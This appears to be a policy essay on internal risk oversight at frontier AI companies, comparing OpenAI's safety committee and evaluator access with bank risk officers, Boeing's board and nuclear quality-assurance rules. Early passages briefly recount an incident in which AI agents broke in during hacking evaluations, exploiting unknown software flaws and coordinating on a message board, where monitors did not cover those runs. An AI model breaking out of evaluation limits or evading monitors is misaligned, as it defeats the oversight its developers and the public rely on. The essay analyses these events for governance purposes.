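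Outsiders do not know whether OpenAI's committee has ever blocked anything. When the Associated Press asked Kolter, he would not say. A veto can work without being used if executives drop plans they expect the committee to reject. The events of November 2023 suggest that a formal power may not always survive a staff revolt, though employees would probably accept a month's delay to one model more easily than the loss of their chief executive.

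The committee also depends on the staff who assess the risks. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had split up its preparedness team before a planned share listing. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) says OpenAI denied disbanding the team. If the report is right, the directors could receive less of the evidence they need to use their powers, even if they keep all of those powers.

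### Outside evaluators and the terms of access

After the break-in, OpenAI invited two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), the investigators spent six days in total at OpenAI's offices, took no payment, and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts of what the agents had done. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report except the description of the investigation's scope and terms. In return, the investigators could state publicly whether OpenAI had removed anything important that they were not allowed to describe. They reported no such removal.

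These terms protected the findings on the agents' behaviour reasonably well, but the scope restricted the investigation more. It concentrated on 7 to 13 July, dates that Fortune (2026) reported OpenAI had set, and excluded OpenAI's own investigation process and planned repairs. The period began on the day the evaluations resumed, after staff had let the June run continue, so almost everything known about the decisions to continue the run and resume the evaluations comes from OpenAI. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims.

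An evaluator that refuses payment from a company can still depend on it for future access. Wijk and colleagues thanked OpenAI for its openness and called the exercise an excellent precedent. The praise may be fair, but a reader cannot tell how a harsher report would have affected their future access. The Decoder reported that METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, with deeper access and possibly over several months. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) found that OpenAI and Anthropic were expanding their work with outside evaluators while doubts remained about the evaluators' independence and the science behind their tests.

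Legal powers do not guarantee full access either. California's complaint accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. Governments can also review models by agreement, but these reviews may not be binding. The United States government examined OpenAI's Astra model before its release in September 2026 and asked for no changes, according to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The voluntary arrangement gave the government no power to approve or refuse the release, as The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) reported.

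### Reviews that changed a release

Astra is also the clearest case of a company's own review changing a launch. In early August 2026, OpenAI's internal evaluations could not rule out that the model had "critical" hacking abilities, the top level in the company's safety framework. OpenAI slowed the release, expanded its testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

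Further tests confirmed the rating. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, described Astra as the company's first model to reach the critical level. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI limited access to the model's most powerful hacking tools. It also reported new checks for suspicious actions, which ask ChatGPT users to review the action but stop the task altogether for software developers. In this case, a threshold written in advance led to a slower and more restricted release.

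The framework may not be the only reason for the slowdown. OpenAI announced it 17 days after disclosing the Hugging Face break-in, when another accident would have been especially damaging. It had also paused some of Astra's training for two weeks because of the break-in. A company under less scrutiny might have interpreted the same test results more leniently.

In at least one other case, in July 2025, Altman postponed the release of a model whose weights anyone would be able to download, saying that OpenAI needed more time for safety tests. The company released it the following month. Companies have little reason to announce that they have delayed a release nobody outside was expecting, so there have probably been more such delays. No frontier company publishes the numbers a researcher would need to estimate how well these reviews work: how many releases they covered, how often they found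 a serious problem and how often executives acted on it.

It is also hard to tell whether a missing function caused any of the failures. An internal auditor at OpenAI might have noticed in the spring of 2026 that the monitors did not cover hacking evaluations, and that alone could have prevented the break-in. But the agents also used previously unknown software flaws, which an auditor would probably have missed too. The on-call staff already knew about the message board when they advised letting the run continue on 27 June, and a risk officer with the same information might have made the same decision.

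## What banking, aviation and nuclear power show

Most of the statistical evidence on whether risk officers and risk committees reduce risk comes from banks. Hundreds of banks do similar business and disclose who oversees their risks, and all of them went through the financial crisis of 2007–2008. Researchers can therefore compare losses at banks that had risk officers or committees with losses at banks that didn't. Aviation and nuclear power have too few companies for this, so the evidence there comes from accidents and the industries' rules.

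### Strong risk officers, weak risk officers

*Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012) provides the most favourable evidence. It scores the strength of risk management from 1994 to 2009 at 72 listed US bank holding companies, which held 78% of the banking system's assets in 2007. Four of the six items in its index concern the risk officer: whether the bank has one, whether that person is an executive, whether they are among the five best-paid executives, and how their pay compares with the chief executive's. The other two are whether the board's risk committee has an independent director with financial experience and whether it meets more often than average.

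The study's main outcome is tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Tail risk averaged 4.7%. Within the same bank over time, a rise of one standard deviation in the index was associated with about 13% lower tail risk the next year, which would reduce a 4.7% fall to about 4.1%. Banks that scored well on the index just before the crisis also had fewer bad loans and better returns during it.

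A cautious bank might both hire a powerful risk officer and avoid dangerous loans, so the officer may not be the cause of its lower risk. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to rule this out by predicting each bank's score from changes at other banks of similar size. The result held, but they accept that the two explanations are very hard to separate. They also could not tell which part of the index explains the result. When they replaced the index with one measure of the officer's power and one of board oversight, neither was significantly linked to tail risk within banks over time.

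Whom a bank's risk officer reports to may matter more than whether the bank has one. *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) examined the share returns of 372 US banks from July 2007 to December 2008. Having a risk officer on the executive board made no significant difference. The study also had data on reporting lines for 85 mostly larger banks. Among these, banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board had returns about 24 percentage points higher than otherwise similar banks, while those whose officer reported to the chief executive had returns about 28 points lower.

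These differences are very large, given that the average bank in this group lost 26%, but they rest on very few banks. Seven risk officers reported to the board and six to the chief executive, so one or two unusual banks could account for much of the result. The study found a similar pattern for risk committees, again in a small sample. Having a committee went with returns about 31 points lower, but each meeting per year went with returns about 5 points higher. On those figures, a committee had to meet about seven times a year before its bank did better than a bank without one, and the average committee met four times.

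*The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, 2017) examined the 157 largest US banks between 1995 and 2010, according to the University of Toronto, Pernell's employer at the time. It found, however, that banks with a chief risk officer used more of the riskiest derivatives, such as credit derivatives and privately negotiated swaps, but not more of safer ones such as futures.

They suggest two reasons. Risk managers had lost influence during the boom of the 1990s and won it back by promising higher profits for a given level of risk, which favoured the new derivatives. Trading managers may also have policed themselves less once a senior executive was responsible for risk. Critics of the three lines model warn about this false sense of security.

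Banks also use derivatives to protect themselves, so holding more of them does not necessarily mean losing more money. A bank that plans to trade more derivatives also has good reason to hire a risk officer first, and Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with larger derivatives trading businesses tended to have stronger risk management. Canada is a further puzzle, since many banks there appointed risk officers before the crisis and mostly avoided this kind of trouble.

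The three results are compatible because the studies measure different things. Pernell, Jung and Dobbin ask whether a bank has a risk officer, while Ellul and Yerramilli mostly measure how much power the officer has. By 2008 every bank in Ellul and Yerramilli's sample had a risk officer under their broad definition, so having one could not explain which banks did well in the crisis. A bank could appoint an officer, trade more derivatives and still lose less on its worst days if the officer had the power to keep positions within limits. There is poor evidence that the title alone reduces risk, moderate evidence that an officer with real authority does, and thinner evidence that reporting to the board helps.

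### When the law forces a bank to comply

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 provided a cleaner test, because it led some banks to add risk oversight functions they had not chosen. Under the act and the rules that followed, listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets needed a board risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion also needed a risk officer. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) uses data on 94 banks from 2005 to 2015 to compare banks that had to add a function with banks that already had it.

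Share prices became less volatile at banks that had to add a risk committee, but no more so than at the other banks, where volatility also fell. Banks that had to add a risk officer ended up somewhat riskier by comparison, though this result disappeared when the researchers left out 2008 and 2009. The later journal version, *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk*, also found no evidence that risk committees or risk officers affected risk.

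Only 14 banks in the main comparison had to add a committee and only 4 had to add a risk officer, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. It also provides little evidence about banks that want these functions. *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* (Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues, 2026) compared both kinds of bank and found that those that created a committee only because the law required it became no safer. Banks that had created one voluntarily had lower tail risk, although their share prices were more volatile overall, and those whose committees had more risk expertise also had fewer bad assets.

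The expertise a board needs is hard to define. Hau and Thum (2024), in *Is Insufficient Supervisory Board Competence a Risk Factor for Banks?*, report that German banks with more competent supervisory boards lost less in the crisis. Aebi and colleagues found that US banks with more former bankers and insurers on their boards did worse, if anything. Directors who have spent their careers taking financial risks may be comfortable with those risks without being good at overseeing them. An AI company that fills its risk committee with former AI executives could have the same problem.

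Stulz and colleagues also interviewed the chairs of 14 bank risk committees and concluded that the committees actively monitored management, although tasks set by regulators took up much of their time. Even an active committee can miss problems. Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?* (2012) pointed out that JPMorgan Chase had both a board risk committee and a chief risk officer when a trading strategy in its London office lost $6 billion.

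### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank had no chief risk officer for about eight months of 2022 and failed in March 2023. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. When it sold some of the bonds at a loss, depositors withdrew $42 billion in a day.

The bank had bought most of those bonds before the vacancy began, while it had both a risk officer and a risk committee, so the vacancy alone does not explain the bank's collapse. The Federal Reserve's *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) attributes it to a broader failure of governance. Managers did not give the board adequate information about risk, and the board did not hold them to account. Executive pay depended on short-term earnings and share returns, with no measure of risk. In May 2022, supervisors criticised the bank's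 board oversight, risk management and internal audit.

In April 2022, Silicon Valley Bank's models showed that it had broken its own limit on interest-rate risk. Managers then assumed that depositors would leave their money in the bank for longer, which lowered the measured risk without changing what the bank owned. A strong risk officer's job is to refuse that kind of adjustment. An AI company could do much the same by changing how it runs a hacking test until the score falls below the threshold in its safety framework.

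James Lam, a risk adviser, told Banking Dive that Silicon Valley Bank had lacked a strong, independent risk officer. When he chaired the risk committee at E*Trade Bank, he tried to protect the risk officer's independence with a written rule that the chief executive would need the committee's approval to hire or fire the officer or change their pay. An AI company could adopt the same rule without first learning more about AI risk.

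### Boeing

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software that relied on a single sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down. Shareholders sued Boeing's directors, arguing that the board had made no serious attempt to oversee safety.

In *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021), a Delaware court allowed the shareholders' main claim to proceed. The shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, and the court had to accept their allegations as true at that stage. They also alleged that the audit committee dealt with risk in general but not aircraft safety, that safety was not a regular item at board meetings, and that managers had no set procedure for reporting safety problems to directors. Some warnings allegedly reached managers but not the board. The court called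 aircraft safety "mission critical" for Boeing, which meant that directors had to make a good-faith effort to monitor it.

The directors settled for $237.5 million, paid by their insurers, without admitting wrongdoing, so no trial tested the allegations. It's also uncertain whether a safety committee would have prevented the crashes. A committee gives people a place to report problems but can't ensure that they do, and somebody would still have had to tell it about the software. Boeing created such a committee in 2019, but in January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because workers had left out the bolts that held it in place.

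The ruling matters for AI companies because OpenAI and Anthropic are also Delaware corporations. Their directors probably have a similar duty to monitor catastrophic risk, which is arguably as central to their business as aircraft safety is to Boeing's. But shareholders can normally enforce that duty only after something has gone badly wrong, and they have to show bad faith rather than carelessness.

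### The nuclear independence rule

US nuclear regulation requires protection for quality-assurance staff from deadline pressure. Appendix B to Part 50 of the federal nuclear regulations, which dates from 1970, covers the design, construction and operation of a plant's safety-related parts. Quality-assurance staff must have the authority to identify problems and check that they are fixed. They must also report to managers senior enough to give them "sufficient independence from cost and schedule when opposed to safety considerations".

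The rule applies the same idea to individual tasks. Someone other than the designer must verify a design, someone other than the worker who did a job must inspect it, and auditors may not have direct responsibility for the area they audit. They can all work for the same company. Under this rule, in the earlier example of the model that helps novices break into networks, the team that trained the model could not be the only one to judge the test result. The people who judged it could not report only to an executive with a launch date to meet.

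The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can stop work when a company breaks the rule. In 1982 it halted safety-related construction at the nearly finished Zimmer plant in Ohio because of quality-assurance failures, and the owners eventually converted the plant to burn coal. Formal compliance has not always prevented serious safety problems. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse, another Ohio plant under the same rule, discovered that leaking acid had eaten most of the way through the reactor's steel lid. In its own review, the operator blamed managers for putting production first. The rule covers every US nuclear plant, so researchers have no comparison group for estimating how many accidents it has prevented.

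### What the law requires of AI companies

| Rule | Internal functions | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| US bank rules | Board risk committee, risk officer and internal audit at large banks | Examiners inspect banks and can demand changes, restrict business or impose fines |
| US nuclear rule | Independent checkers and auditors | Inspectors work at the plants; the regulator can fine operators or halt work |
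| EU Code of Practice | Board-level oversight, risk owners, an executive who monitors risk, and assurance for the board | Signing is voluntary; the European Commission enforces the law behind the code |
| California's SB 53 | Governance practices of the company's choosing, and an anonymous reporting channel | The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation |
| Federal proposals | None among the main provisions | None yet, because Congress has not passed them |

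Since 2018, banks have needed a risk committee only if they have at least $50 billion in assets. The Federal Reserve now requires those with at least $100 billion to have a risk officer, who must report to both the committee and the chief executive.

The EU Code comes closest to the bank model. Its commitment on allocating responsibility for systemic risk (the EU's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models) covers the board and all three lines of defence. Under the Code, the executive who monitors risk should not also run research or product development, which would rule out much of the overlap of duties in posts like Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. Companies can use external reviewers as well as internal auditors for assurance.

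Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that refuse, as Meta did, must show compliance another way. The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models in August 2026 and can fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Those powers are four months old, so it is too early to say how closely officials will examine reporting lines.

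California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and describe the internal governance practices used to implement it. It does not require a risk officer, an internal audit team or a board risk committee. Because a company can break the law by breaking its own framework, a precise promise carries more legal risk than a vague one. The attorney general can more easily check whether a named council reviewed a model than whether an "appropriate governance function" did, the phrase Google DeepMind now uses. Without minimum requirements, the law may therefore encourage companies to write the kind of vague frameworks that SaferAI marks down.

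Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals that members of Congress had put forward by 4 December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies, while the revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. These provisions would make the government responsible for the independent check rather than specifying how companies should organise their own. That would help where executives overrule their own staff, but the evaluators would still depend on people inside the company to tell them what to examine.

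### Does the comparison hold?

Banks have decades of loss records, so a risk officer who says a loan portfolio is dangerous can point to similar portfolios that failed. Nobody has comparable records for catastrophes caused by AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that the field lacks a stable scientific consensus, partly because the technology changes fast, and that most AI risk standards date from before general-purpose models. Few auditors understand the models well enough to dispute a developer's account of them.

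The two industries also differ in who bears the losses. Most of the bank studies measure risk by share prices, so they show whether these functions protect investors. A pandemic started with a model's help would mostly harm people who own no shares in the company that built it. Even a board risk committee that served shareholders perfectly could accept too much of that risk. This objection seems to me more serious than the lack of data, because better measurement would not remove it.

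Strong regulators also set these industries apart from AI less than it may seem. Federal Reserve supervisors had identified many of Silicon Valley Bank's weaknesses but did not force it to fix them in time, and the Federal Aviation Administration had delegated much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees. Regulators in these industries have never been fully reliable at catching what companies' internal oversight misses, and external oversight of AI companies is weaker still.

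Defenders of the comparison reply that a company can copy roles and reporting lines even where it cannot copy the measurements. Under Appendix B, a nuclear inspector must be someone other than the person who did the work, but does not have to calculate the probability of a meltdown. Boeing's directors could have asked for a safety report at every meeting without a new way of measuring software risk. Silicon Valley Bank had well-established measures of interest-rate risk, but its managers changed the assumptions when the results were inconvenient.

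I find this reply mostly convincing, and Stulz and colleagues' argument about banks gives a further reason to accept it. They think a simple lender can leave risk to its audit committee, because ordinary accounts show how its loans are doing. A separate risk committee becomes worth having when the board must rely on specialised measures that managers produce themselves, with no standard rules for producing them. Safety tests at a frontier AI company fit this description rather well.

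An independent risk officer can insist that the directors see a worrying test result, that nobody changes the threshold afterwards, and that the testers get their three weeks. But if the officer and the research lead disagree about whether the model is dangerous, neither has a record of past losses to settle the argument, and the directors will have to decide whom to believe.
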